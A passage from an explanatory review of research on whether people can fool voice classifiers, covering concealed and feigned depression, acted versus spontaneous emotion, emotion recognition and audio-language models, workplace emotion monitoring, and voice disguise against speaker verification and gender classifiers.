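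The same is true of the largest drop in the table, to 56.25%, which occurred when naive Bayes used timing alone. It missed three depressed speakers in the natural test and four in the concealed test, but its false alarms rose from one to three. The drop is therefore weak evidence that people can hide depression by changing their timing.

### What changed in the speakers' voices

Solomon and colleagues also looked for individual features that separated the two groups. They took seven statistics, such as the average and the range, for pitch, loudness and each of 12 MFCCs, for a total of 98 measures. For each measure, they tested whether the depressed and the healthy speaker in each matched pair differed, and counted it as a possible sign of depression if at least six of the eight pairs did. They found 24 such measures in natural speech and 17 in concealed speech, including 14 that appeared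 in both.

Of the 17 measures that separated the groups in concealed speech, 14 had also done so in natural speech, and the researchers conclude from this overlap that an automated system may be hard to fool. But a classifier trained on natural speech relies on all 24 measures that separated the groups there, and ten of those no longer met the cut-off once people tried to hide their depression.

The overlap may also have little to do with depression. Voices vary from person to person, and MFCCs differ markedly between speakers, so many of these tests would find a difference even between two healthy people. For MFCCs, the tests also counted differences in either direction, so a measure could qualify if the depressed speaker had the higher value in three pairs and the lower value in another three. The same pairs of people appeared in both conditions, so differences between their voices would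 persist however well the depressed speakers hid their mood. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that depression needn't be the only cause of the differences.

The loudness and pitch results are easier to interpret because those tests looked only for lower values in the depressed speaker. The same four of seven loudness measures met the cut-off in both natural and concealed speech, and average loudness differed in five pairs in each condition. Talking louder is one of the easiest changes a speaker can make, so these speakers may not have thought of it or may not have kept it up.

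Average pitch changed much more. It was significantly lower in the depressed speaker in five of the eight pairs during natural speech, but in only one pair during concealment. The depressed speakers had probably raised their pitch, but the tests could not detect whether any of them raised it above their healthy partner's.

The depressed speakers seem to have varied their pitch too much when they tried to sound well. Most healthy speakers had an average pitch deviation between 16 and 22 Hz. Many depressed speakers were below that range when they spoke naturally and above it when they tried to sound well. A naive Bayes classifier can link values on both sides of the healthy range to depression, so it may have detected some speakers because they overshot. The paper doesn't report which features led to each decision, so this explanation is untested.

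Some of the extra variation may have come from the higher pitch itself, since the team measured variation in hertz. But to push a deviation of 14 Hz above 22 Hz through higher pitch alone, a depressed speaker would have to raise every pitch by nearly eight semitones, twice the average rise that Pisanski and colleagues recorded when men tried to sound small. Speakers who far exceeded the healthy range had probably made their intonation livelier as well.

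The range of 16 to 22 Hz comes from only a few people and isn't a general standard for healthy speech. Participants who weren't native English speakers tended to vary their pitch more, whether or not they were depressed. Such results can also be unstable. In the paper's ranking of features, average deviation of pitch came first, with an information score of 0.594, while the standard deviation of pitch came near the bottom, with 0.095, although both measure how much pitch varies.

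### How much eight people can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For small samples, statisticians can calculate it exactly from the binomial distribution. If a classifier's true sensitivity is p, the chance that it flags exactly k of eight depressed speakers is

C(8, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from eight. The lower end of the interval is the sensitivity at which six or more flags would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the sensitivity at which six or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

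| Result | Observed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, natural speech | 8 of 9 (89%) | 52% to nearly 100% |
| Sensitivity, concealed speech | 6 of 8 (75%) | 35% to 97% |
| Accuracy, natural test | 15 of 17 (88%) | 64% to 99% |
| Accuracy, concealed test | 13 of 16 (81%) | 54% to 96% |

The classifier might detect anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the people who try to hide mild or moderate depression. If its true sensitivity had fallen to 50%, it would still have had about a 14% chance of flagging at least six of the eight speakers.

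With only eight speakers, the experiment was also very unlikely to show a statistically significant fall in sensitivity unless concealment worked for almost everyone. The usual test for before-and-after results counts only the people whose result changed. If concealment had no effect and two speakers' results changed, both would change in the same direction half the time. To reach the usual 5% significance threshold, at least six of the eight speakers would have had to go from flagged to cleared, with none going the other way.

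To measure a sensitivity of around 75% to within ten percentage points either way, a larger experiment would need about 72 depressed speakers trying to hide their condition.

The intervals account only for chance in who took part, not for how the team chose the features. Solomon and colleagues selected features by comparing all the participants, then tested the classifiers on the same people, one at a time. Each test speaker had therefore already influenced which features the classifier used. With 98 measures and 17 people, some measures will separate the groups by luck, and this method tends to choose them.

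That problem probably raised the accuracy on natural speech more than on concealed speech. Features chosen because they worked on one set of recordings usually work less well on another, even if the speakers do nothing different. This could explain why the classifiers also got worse at recognising the healthy speakers. It could also explain part of the fall in sensitivity, in which case concealment had even less effect than the table suggests.

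The paper is also unclear about which features worked best. According to the text, naive Bayes reached its high accuracy with two features, total reading time and pitch deviation. But in the results table, the pair that first reaches 82.35% is pitch deviation and articulation rate.

### What the speakers knew and what they had to hide

The paper's introduction and methods section describe the depressed speakers' preparation differently. According to the introduction, they did the tasks naturally, then received a brief explanation of how software might detect depression from their voices, and then tried to avoid detection. According to the methods section, the order of the question sets was random and the explanation left out which vocal cues the team was studying. If the introduction is right, the speakers had some useful knowledge and had already practised the reading; if the methods section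 is right, they were closer to naive speakers. Either way, they were not fully informed, because they never saw a score and so could not adjust their voices in response to one.

The natural question set may also have helped some participants prepare for the concealment task. Its questions covered what they thought the physical signs of depression were and how they had hidden their depression in the past, so anyone who answered them first had a chance to plan.

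The questions in the concealment task were probably harder to answer in a cheerful voice than those in the natural task. For concealment, the interviewer asked people to describe their own experiences of depression, to simulate the difficulty of hiding strong emotions in everyday life. A commercial check-in question like "How was your day?" gives the speaker an easier subject. The reading task used the same passage in both conditions, but it came straight after the questions, so the emotional topic could have affected the readings too.

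Because the healthy speakers didn't try to change their voices, the experiment can't separate signs of depression from signs of effort. Healthy people trying hard to sound well might also vary their pitch by more than 22 Hz, and a classifier that flags unusually varied pitch would then flag them too. Solomon and colleagues recognise this gap and cite a 1997 study by Anolli and Ciceri, in which healthy liars paused more and either flattened their tone or let it vary more. The depressed speakers' exaggerated pitch variation may therefore be common among people who are pretending, whatever their mental health.

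Solomon and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they write that their results show good potential for "deception-proof" monitoring. Most of the eight speakers failed to fool the classifiers, but they had only one attempt and knew little about what the software measured. Speakers with more practice or an easier subject to talk about might do better. People with severe depression might do worse, since they may have stronger signs to hide and less energy to hide them.

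### Later work on concealment

Solomon and colleagues planned a larger study. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication and no experiment in which depressed people try to hide their condition from a modern neural network using only their voices. Later researchers of hidden depression studied other things.

*Catching Elusive Depression via Facial Micro-Expression Recognition* (2023) proposes detecting depression from the face rather than the voice, by looking for brief movements that contradict a person's cheerful manner.

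In *DepFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether people can hide depression, but they use artificial speech. They study "camouflaged depression", in which depressed people keep their language positive or neutral. In nearly 10,000 utterances from the DAIC-WOZ interviews, they found that depressed speakers used negative language much more often than healthy speakers. A classifier trained on these interviews can therefore learn to detect negative words instead of a depressed voice, so a depressed person who chose cheerful words might go undetected.

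To discourage this, Li and colleagues generated new training examples. One network reduces a recording to 32 numbers related to the severity of depression. During training, it loses points if another program can use those numbers to identify the speaker or the speech sounds. A speech generator then combines the numbers with a chosen speaker's voice and a new text. The result is a depressed-sounding voice saying something positive. When the team added these examples to the training data for three depression classifiers, macro-F1 rose by 9%, 12% and 5%. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over the depressed and healthy groups.)

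This may help with people who change their words but not their voices. It can't show what happens when people change their voices, because the software is designed to preserve the depressed sound. The 32 numbers also indicate depression only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.693. Li and colleagues describe speech as relatively difficult to manipulate intentionally, but they didn't test this with speakers who were trying to do so.

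In *Method Matters* (2025), people's own ratings of their distress identified depression with 86% accuracy. Adding acoustic features raised this to 92%, although the improvement was statistically uncertain (p = 0.1). The researchers note that their participants had no incentive to misrepresent their condition. If an employer or insurer were going to see the result, people could easily falsify a self-rating. A voice recording would then be more useful, provided that voices are harder to falsify, which the Nottingham experiment was too small to establish.

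### Healthy people imitating depression

In *Feigned Depression and Feigned Sleepiness* (2004), Reilly, Cannizzaro, Harel and Snyder recorded 22 people who had no psychiatric or neurological illness. Each person talked freely about a cartoon, counted from 1 to 10 and held an "a" sound for about five seconds. They did all three tasks in their normal voice, as if they were depressed, and as if they were sleepy, in varying order. None of them knew the purpose of the study.

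The speakers changed their speaking rate significantly when they pretended to be depressed, in both free speech and counting. They presumably slowed down, since that is the obvious way to imitate depression. They also changed their rate when they pretended to be sleepy, and the two performances did not differ significantly in rate. Pitch range didn't change significantly in either performance on any of the tasks. Reilly and colleagues conclude that people have some conscious control of their speech rate, but that the speakers did not convincingly change their pitch range.

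The pitch result leaves open whether people can change their range. With 22 people, a test of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is at least about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. The researchers could easily have missed a smaller effect, or one that only some speakers produced. People also hold a sustained "a" at a steady pitch in any mood, so speakers had little room to sound flatter on that task.

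In the same year, members of the same team studied real depression. Cannizzaro, Harel and colleagues (2004) analysed videotaped interviews with seven patients in *Voice acoustical measurement of the severity of major depression*. Patients with more severe depression spoke more slowly. Pitch variability also correlated strongly with severity, but the correlation fell just short of statistical significance. The share of time spent pausing correlated moderately with severity, but not significantly. With only seven patients, a correlation has to be about 0.75 or stronger to reach significance.

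Studies of other patients support the finding on speed. *Vocal Indicators of Mood Change in Depression* (Ellgring and Scherer, 1996) reports that 16 patients spoke faster and paused for less time in interviews after they had recovered than while they were depressed. The review *Digital Phenotyping for Differential Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode* describes another study that followed patients over time, in which speech rate, pause time and the delay before answering were all related to clinicians' ratings of severity. A person feigning depression could change all three just by talking more slowly and waiting longer.

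Healthy speakers can therefore imitate one of the more consistent signs of depression without training. Whether their unchanged pitch range would reveal the imitation depends on the classifier. *Natural Language Processing as an Emerging Tool to Detect Late-Life Depression*, another review, reports that more severe depression often goes with slower and more monotonous speech. A classifier trained on such speech would detect the slowness in the imitators' voices but no monotone. Other patients, such as those Wadle and colleagues recorded, varied their pitch more when they felt worse, and a classifier trained on them wouldn't treat monotonous speech as a sign of depression.

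In the previous section's invented example, Classifier A, a healthy speaker who imitated both long pauses and flat pitch scored 1.4, above the threshold of 1.0. A speaker who lengthened their pauses by the same amount, one standard deviation, but didn't change their pitch would score only 0.8 and would not be flagged. To reach the threshold through pauses alone, they would have to lengthen their pauses by 1.25 standard deviations.

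People who imitate depression may well exaggerate by this much. *The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion* (2019) cites earlier work in which acted speech was more intense than natural emotional speech and lacked some of its nuances. Real patients' speaking speed can change too little from day to day for anyone to hear, whereas an actor will usually slow down enough for other people to notice.

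The similarity between feigned depression and feigned sleepiness suggests that the speakers were imitating low energy in general rather than anything specific to depression. That could be enough to fool a classifier that has learned only to separate depressed speakers from healthy, alert ones. A clinician who heard the same recording might ask about sleep to check whether the person was just tired. Reilly and colleagues didn't run the recordings through a classifier, so their experiment doesn't show how often either performance would fool one.

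Little other research has examined the voices of people feigning mental illness. Najolia studied feigned schizophrenia in a 2013 dissertation, but schizophrenia and depression can affect the voice differently, so the results may not apply to depression. No published experiment appears to have tested a trained classifier on people feigning depression.

### Is feigning easier than hiding?

Healthy people can probably feign depression more easily than depressed people can hide it. Feigning it takes little energy because the speaker can slow down and speak more softly, while hiding it may require speaking faster and louder despite tiredness and trouble concentrating. People also tend to pause more when they invent an answer, which helps someone feigning depression but hinders someone hiding it.

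The way a clinic uses repeated recordings can add to the difference between hiding and feigning. Suppose each attempt at either succeeds half the time, and the clinic follows up with anyone the software flags at least once in four check-ins. To avoid a follow-up, a depressed person has to succeed all four times, which happens about 6% of the time. A healthy person feigning depression has to succeed only once, which happens about 94% of the time. If the clinic averaged the four scores instead, this difference would disappear.

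Pitch is a partial exception, because it is easier to raise than to lower. The two experiments are consistent with this. Solomon's speakers appear to have raised their pitch and made it more varied, while Reilly's speakers didn't measurably narrow their range. However, the teams measured pitch variation in different ways and studied different people, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Neither experiment directly tests whether feigning depression is easier than hiding it. Solomon's team tested classifiers but deliberately left out healthy people pretending to be depressed. Reilly's team recorded such people but measured only their speaking rate and pitch range. Solomon's speakers had a harder task, because they had to discuss their depression while hiding it, whereas Reilly's described a cartoon or counted to ten. Even if Reilly's speakers had fooled a classifier more often, the easier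 task could have been the reason.

A direct comparison would also have to account for the classifier's mistakes when nobody is pretending. The released Kintsugi model, for instance, flags about 29% of healthy speakers who aren't acting. If 20 healthy people pretended to be depressed and the model flagged six of them, the acting might have made no difference, since we would expect the model to flag about six anyway.

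## Performed and suppressed emotion in emotion classifiers

Many emotion classifiers learn to label deliberate performances because their training recordings come from actors. Depression classifiers learn from people who answered a questionnaire or saw a clinician, and a deliberate performance in a depression test would count as deception.

### What the training recordings contain

*Good vibrations*, a review of how people express positive emotions with their voices, notes that spontaneous recordings are more natural, but acted ones give more experimental control and more accurate acoustic measurements. A researcher can ask 20 actors to say the same sentence angrily, but can't easily make 20 people angry and get them all to say it.

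Collections of emotional speech differ in who is speaking and in how much the words reveal about the emotion, as descriptions in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) show.

| Collection | Speakers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D, RAVDESS | Actors | Fixed neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock" |
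| eNTERFACE'05 | People performing scripted lines | Sentences written to express the target emotion |
| IEMOCAP | Actors in two-person conversations | Partly scripted |
| MELD | Actors in the television series *Friends* | Scripted dialogue |
| CMU-MOSEI | People giving opinions in online videos | Their own |
| MSP-Podcast | People talking on podcasts | Their own |

EmoDB, an older German collection, also consists of actors speaking set everyday sentences. A classifier trained on CREMA-D can't learn much from the words, because the same sentences occur with every emotion. In eNTERFACE'05, the words alone usually indicate the emotion. When Jing and Laban gave only the transcripts to GPT-audio, an OpenAI model that accepts text and sound, it chose the right emotion out of six about 85% of the time.

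### Displayed and felt emotion

The output "angry" can mean that the speaker sounds angry or is angry, and it can be right in one sense but wrong in the other.

| Speaker | Output | If the label means displayed emotion | If the label means felt emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels calm, performs anger | Angry | Correct | False alarm |
| Feels calm, performs anger | Calm | Miss | Correct |
| Feels angry, sounds calm | Calm | Correct | Miss |
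| Feels angry, sounds calm | Angry | False alarm | Correct |

Suppose 1,000 customers phone a company. A hundred of them are angry, but 40 of those stay polite, and 30 calm customers put on an angry voice to get a faster refund. A classifier that identified every displayed emotion correctly would flag 60 + 30 = 90 callers as angry. It would miss 40 of the 100 callers who felt angry, a sensitivity of only 60%, and a third of its flags would be wrong. To improve on those figures, the software would need to detect some trace of the real feeling that a performance doesn't hide, because recognizing displays better wouldn't help.

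Training on listeners' judgements penalises a classifier for detecting anger that the listeners didn't hear, so it does little to teach the classifier any trace that suppressed anger leaves in the voice.

### Acted and spontaneous speech compared

In *Authentic and play-acted vocal emotion expressions reveal acoustic differences*, Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer (2011) compared the acoustics of spontaneous and performed emotional speech. They selected 80 fragments from archived German radio interviews in which people were angry, afraid, sad or joyful, or described emotional events such as the death of a child. The fragments contained no emotional keywords and lasted just under two seconds on average. Forty-two actors, most of them professionals, re-enacted the interviews. Each actor received the transcript, a description of the situation and the name of the emotion, and could repeat the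 passage until satisfied.

Jürgens and colleagues expected the actors to exaggerate by speaking faster and at a higher pitch, but average pitch, speaking rate and articulation rate didn't differ measurably. The actors did vary their pitch more, with a standard deviation about 7.8 Hz higher. Their vowels also had more shimmer and other signs of a breathier voice, although these differences were significant for "a" and "e" but not "i". They cite earlier work that also found more varied pitch in acting, including a 1972 comparison between a radio announcer's report of the Hindenburg airship crash and an actor's re-enactment.

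Some of these differences could come from stage training. To test this, Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, had 39 people without professional training re-enact the same interviews. For each of the resulting 240 clips, 32 listeners chose one of four emotions and decided whether the speaker was acting.

| | Spontaneous | Professional actors | Non-actors |
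|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch variation (standard deviation) | 23.2 Hz | 31.0 Hz | 33.1 Hz |
| Judged authentic | 72.7% | 42.5% | 50.9% |
| Emotion identified correctly | 46% | 45% | 43% |

The non-actors varied their pitch about as much as the professionals, so training doesn't explain that difference. Reading might explain it, because the speakers worked from a sheet and didn't have to memorize the passages. Training seems to better explain some of the vowel differences. For example, the first formant in "a" was less sharply defined in the actors' speech than in spontaneous speech or the non-actors' versions.

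Listeners judged authenticity correctly 59.8% of the time. Two thirds of the clips were acted, so answering "acted" every time would have scored 66.7%. Listeners tended to believe the speaker, and believed non-actors more often than professionals. *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures* (Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues, 2013) had reported a similar rate, 58.7%, among 120 listeners in Germany, Romania and Indonesia.

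Software might do little better with pitch variation alone. The standard errors in the 2015 paper imply that individual clips differed from their group's average by roughly 17 to 22 Hz, about twice the gap between the acted and spontaneous averages. If the values were normally distributed, a program using only this feature to separate equal numbers of acted and spontaneous clips would be right about 60% of the time. Combining several features could improve its accuracy.

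*The Mirror to Our Soul?* reports more favourable results for listeners, who rated spontaneous expressions as more genuinely emotional than posed ones, even after the researchers accounted for how intense the emotions sounded. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of the 2015 experiment. Listeners can rate spontaneous clips higher on average and still often misjudge individual clips, and the 2015 listeners also called spontaneous clips authentic more often than acted ones.

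Extra pitch variation may make some performed emotions easier to recognise and others harder. In both the 2013 and 2015 experiments, listeners recognised anger better when professionals acted it and sadness better when it was spontaneous. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that people associate a lively melody with anger and a flat one with sadness. If classifiers have learned the same association, they should recognise performed anger easily, but performed sadness may sound too lively. The depressed speakers in Solomon's experiment also seemed to vary their pitch too much when they tried to sound well.

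These comparisons don't isolate felt emotion, however. A researcher labeled the emotion in each radio clip from its context, so an interview about a loss counted as sad, and nobody measured what the speakers felt. The actors were told to imagine the situation and feel their way into it, so some may have felt the emotion they were performing.

### Testing a podcast-trained classifier on actors

Some SER software gives scores instead of names of emotions. The usual scores are arousal, valence (how positive the speaker sounds) and dominance (how much in control). Researchers compare them with listeners' ratings using the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

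CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of scores + variance of ratings + (difference between their averages)²)

It is 1 if the scores and ratings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if all the scores are too high or too spread out.

*Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition* (2022) reports how several networks trained on natural speech from MSP-Podcast performed on the acted conversations in IEMOCAP. These are the results for the best network, a version of wav2vec 2.0.

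| Score | CCC on podcasts | CCC on IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| Dominance | 0.634 | 0.518 |
| Valence | 0.635 | 0.448 |

Agreement with listeners fell but remained substantial, especially for arousal. A classifier trained on natural speech therefore responds to performances much as listeners do. If it were meant to measure felt emotion, many of those responses would be errors. Part of the drop may come from differences in recording conditions or in how the two groups of listeners rated speech, so it can't be attributed to acting alone. Agreement fell further for an older type of network, with a 34% drop in CCC for arousal.

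Training a product on actors and using it on customers reverses the change, and the loss may differ in size. The spontaneous speakers in the radio clips varied their pitch less than the actors did, so a classifier trained on actors might underestimate arousal in ordinary callers.

### Hiding an emotion

The actors in these experiments had to add an emotion to their voices, and nobody was asked to suppress one. The results can therefore only suggest which parts of the voice a speaker would have to change to hide an emotion.

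Anger tends to make speech louder and higher in pitch. In the 2011 study, angry fragments averaged 6 syllables per second and sad ones 5 with pauses included. Articulation rates, which exclude pauses, didn't differ, so the angry speakers were mainly pausing less. A speaker would therefore have to talk more quietly, lower their pitch and pause more to hide anger, and would have to do roughly the reverse to hide sadness.

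Pisanski's speakers could barely lower their pitch below its normal level, but this limit shouldn't matter much for hiding anger, because an angry person's pitch has already risen and they only need to bring it back down. Voice quality may be harder to restore. Jürgens and colleagues point out that emotions cause physical reactions that affect the voice and that people don't fully control. An angry speaker might restore their usual pitch and loudness but still sound somewhat tense.

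Most of Aucouturier's participants did not notice changes in the emotional tone of their own voices, so people who suppress an emotion may also fail to notice what remains of it in their voices. Solomon's depressed speakers tried to hide something they felt, but depression lasts for weeks or longer and may affect the voice differently from a burst of anger.

None of this shows how often a classifier or a listener would detect a suppressed emotion. To measure that, researchers would need to provoke an emotion and record the same people both expressing and hiding it. They would also need to ask the speakers how they felt each time, because trying to sound calm could calm someone down. Listeners' labels wouldn't be enough, since listeners would mark a successfully hidden emotion as absent.

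### How much the words count

Some classifiers that receive only audio still use the speaker's words, which stay the same when the speaker changes only their tone. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested this with the same podcast-trained version of wav2vec 2.0. They transcribed the test recordings automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral voice, so that on average only the words conveyed emotion.

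The CCC, which measures agreement with listeners, fell from 0.745 to 0.041 for arousal and almost as far for dominance. For valence, it fell only from 0.634 to 0.386, about 60% of its original value. A leading earlier system had reached only 0.377 for valence on the original recordings of the speakers' real voices. The automatic transcripts had a word error rate of about 35%, so the test may understate how much the classifier uses words.

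*Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition* reports a similar test with human transcripts of part of the collection, in which the CCC for valence fell from 0.635 to 0.426. When the team trained only the final layer of the pretrained network, the CCC on synthetic speech was 0.021. The network had therefore learned to predict valence from the words during its training on emotion labels.

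Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also synthesised sentences such as "That was an excellent flight" with different adjectives. On a scale from 0 to 1, average valence was 0.395 for negative sentences, 0.565 for neutral ones and 0.692 for positive ones, although the gap between neutral and positive wasn't statistically significant. Adding "not" to the negative sentences lowered their average slightly, to 0.372, when it should have made them less negative. In the podcast recordings, speech with more negations tended to have lower valence ratings, and the classifier seems to have learned this link without learning how "not" changes a sentence's meaning.

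A customer who said "this is terrible" in a bright, energetic voice might therefore get a high arousal score and a low valence score, which is also the usual pattern for anger. Someone who followed a polite script in a tense voice might get a higher valence score than their tone alone would produce. The wording would hardly affect the arousal score in either case.

### Audio-language models

Audio-language models are large language models that accept sound as well as text. A company can give one the audio of a call and ask how the customer feels, without training a separate classifier. Chen and colleagues tested five of these models, released by Google, Alibaba and Baichuan, on neutral sentences that actors spoke with different emotions. Given only the audio, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 34.9% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 16.9%.

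Adding a transcript raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 41.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's from 34.0% to 19.8%, even though that model still received the same audio. No model scored above 22.7% on laughter, sighs and other wordless sounds, which is below the 32.6% that always choosing the most common answer would achieve.

Studies from 2026 also found that many models rely on the words. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) reports that four models, including OpenAI's GPT-audio-mini, mostly answered "neutral" when the words were neutral but the voice was emotional. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), researchers tested three models on sentences spoken in seven styles, where random guessing would be 14.3% accurate. Qwen2-Audio identified the tone 19.7% of the time and Chroma 22.6%. Chroma labelled "Go to hell!" as angry and a weather forecast as neutral in all seven styles, which included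 whispering and laughing, so a speaker could not have changed either label through tone.

Qwen2.5-Omni reached 53.7% in the same test, and its answers changed with the voice even when the words were neutral. But it labeled sad speech "sleepy". In Reilly's experiment, people feigning depression and people feigning sleepiness also spoke at similar rates. Chen's team found that the same model did much worse when given a transcript, so how a company sets up a model may matter as much as which one it chooses.

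Jing and Laban studied what happens when words and tone disagree. They estimated valence, arousal and dominance separately from the words (t) and the sound (a), then calculated the distance between the two:

distance = √((valenceₜ − valenceₐ)² + (arousalₜ − arousalₐ)² + (dominanceₜ − dominanceₐ)²)

A statistical model converted each distance into a conflict score from 0 to 1, which correlated at 0.65 with people's judgements of mismatch. When GPT-audio received both the recording and the transcript, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score raised its odds of error by 25% on eNTERFACE'05, 20% on CMU-MOSEI and 15% on MELD. These effects are modest. On MELD, where GPT-audio was wrong about 42% of the time with a simple prompt, a 15% increase in the odds would raise the error rate to about 45%.

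Jing and Laban found no statistically clear effect in the two other model families they tested on MELD and CMU-MOSEI. The conflict score may also be too low for some recordings, because the software that estimated emotion from the sound was another version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on MSP-Podcast, and its valence estimates may partly reflect the words.

A mismatch between words and tone wouldn't reliably help someone mislead GPT-audio either. When the two conflicted, the model made more errors on neutral speech in MELD and happy speech in CMU-MOSEI, but fewer on angry speech in both datasets. An angry speaker who chose mild words could be easier to classify correctly, perhaps because anger sounds so distinctive.

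### Workers who change their tone

Many service jobs already require employees to manage the feelings they show, which sociologists call emotional labour. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 adult workers in the United States about software that infers emotions. The workers saw it as a deep violation of privacy. The researchers conclude that the software may enforce employers' expectations about emotional displays, such as a happy smile from someone who feels sad or upset. Workers may also put on such displays to hide their real feelings from the software.

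Participants in related research by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues expected that they would conform to this kind of monitoring through emotional labour, or refuse it, for instance by quitting. The University of Michigan School of Information describes workers who said that emotional surveillance made them anxious and distracted, partly because they were trying to get a favourable reading from the system.

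These findings are based on what people said they do or would do. Fifteen interviews can reveal a motive for masking, but they can't show how common masking is or whether a worker's pitch, loudness or speaking rate changed. Even if the voice did change, the software's result might not, especially if the software relied on the words spoken.

Researchers could measure the effect of monitoring by comparing how workers' voices change after it begins with how unmonitored colleagues' voices change over the same period. Without the unmonitored group, researchers could mistake the effects of a new script or a busier season for masking. Such a study would be difficult in the European Union, where the AI Act bans most emotion inference at work.

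## What studies of disguised identity and gender show

Researchers have tested speakers who alter their voices against identity and gender classifiers far more often than against mood classifiers, partly for practical reasons. The researchers already know who is speaking, so they don't need a questionnaire or a clinician to check whether the software was right. Speaker recognition software also makes few mistakes on normal voices, so most of the extra mistakes it makes when speakers disguise their voices must come from the disguise.

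*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classified 1944 report from Bell Laboratories on identifying speakers in intercepted enemy radio traffic. The engineers understood that deliberate disguise could change a person's acoustic patterns. They planned a disguise experiment but may never have completed it.

### Sounding older or younger

Speaker verification software checks whether two recordings come from the same person, for example when a bank compares a caller's voice with one on file. It can wrongly reject the right person or accept someone else. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common.

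*Voice impersonators can fool speaker recognition systems* (2017), a press release about work by Rosa González Hautamäki and her team, describes how 60 Finnish speakers tried to sound like an old person and like a child. The speakers, 31 women and 29 men aged 18 to 73, had no acting training. Each read 13 short sentences in a normal voice and in both disguises, then repeated everything in a second session. They decided for themselves what an old person or a child sounds like, and used only their own voices.

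González Hautamäki, Hautamäki and Kinnunen (2019), in *On the limits of automatic speaker verification*, ran these recordings through two systems. The i-vector system uses an older statistical method, and the x-vector system uses a neural network to produce a speech embedding. Both compared the recordings with a sample of each person's normal voice.

| Voice | Women, i-vector | Women, x-vector | Men, i-vector | Men, x-vector |
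|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.7% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Trying to sound old | 24.2% | 17.1% | 18.8% | 15.1% |
| Trying to sound like a child | 32.9% | 17.6% | 29.1% | 25.5% |

The neural network did better than the older system on every type of voice, but its error rate rose by a larger factor, about tenfold for women and up to sixteenfold for men.

The disguises worked better than these figures suggest. Calculating an equal error rate involves resetting the threshold to suit disguised voices, which a bank wouldn't do. The team also scaled the i-vector scores so that positive values favour the same person and negative values a different person. The average score for normal speech was 4.4 for women and 7.0 for men, but for the child voice it was about −4.0 for both. A system that accepted any positive score would have rejected most of the child-voice recordings.

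Some speakers lowered their scores much more than others. The child voice lowered men's scores by 11.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.0 points between speakers. If the drops were normally distributed, about a quarter of men would have lowered their score by less than 7 points, too little to take a man with an average score below zero.

Pitch changed most clearly. Speakers raised it for both disguises, and more for the child voice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Automatic Speaker Verification Systems Can Be Fooled by Disguising Your Voice*. Speaking rate changed little, perhaps because the sentences were so short. Formants also changed, but differently from speaker to speaker.

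González Hautamäki and colleagues then compared 15 measurements between each person's stored and test recordings to see which differences best explained the drop in score. The difference in typical pitch explained it best for both sexes and both systems, even though the systems use MFCCs as features, not pitch. A high voice has widely spaced harmonics, so a program has fewer points from which to estimate the shape of the spectrum, and this changes the MFCCs. Speakers who raised their pitch therefore changed features that nobody could adjust on purpose.

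In a later listening test, some of the "old" and "young" voices didn't convince people that the speaker was that age, yet the same recordings had raised the software's error rates several times over. In *Perceptual Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Voice Disguise by Age Modification*, Gonzalez Hautamäki, Kanervisto and colleagues (2018) call disguise a "low-effort" way to fool speaker recognition.

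Other teams have studied fake foreign accents, raised and lowered pitch, whispering and shouting. González Hautamäki and colleagues conclude from this work that changes in speaking style have a profound effect on speaker verification. They add that it is unclear which disguise works best, because the studies used recordings and methods too different to compare easily.

### Hiding gender from a classifier

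Someone who avoids recognition only has to stop sounding like one person. To change the output of a gender classifier, a speaker has to sound like a member of the other group. *The Vocal Adversary*, a master's thesis by van Bemmel (2022), examines whether people can do this to protect their privacy when they talk to a voice assistant. (Van Bemmel also submitted a conference paper from the project with Liu, Vaessen and Larson.)

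One woman and one man, both untrained native speakers of Dutch, read 251 words of an English children's story in 20 conditions. Besides their normal voices, these included:

- five changes made with the voice alone: a whisper, a loud stage whisper, a low robot voice, a high robot voice and an "overly happy" voice
- four made with the hands, such as pinching the nose or pulling the cheeks
- eight that used an object, such as a pen between the teeth, a cup over the mouth or a running fan in front of it
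- two that added an effect with audio software

The classifiers covered the main types in use. M5 is a small neural network that works directly on the sound wave, WavLM is a large pretrained network, and the X-Vector network uses MFCCs. The project trained or adapted each network on three collections of speech. Van Bemmel also tested a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier, using ten acoustic features, including pitch, loudness, jitter and shimmer.

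The table shows how often the software correctly labelled the man as male when he used only his voice. Each range covers the results from the three training collections.

| The man's voice | M5 | WavLM | X-Vector | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overly happy | 0–92% | 13–42% | 0–71% | 0% |
| Whisper | 4–100% | 88–100% | 8–100% | 0% |
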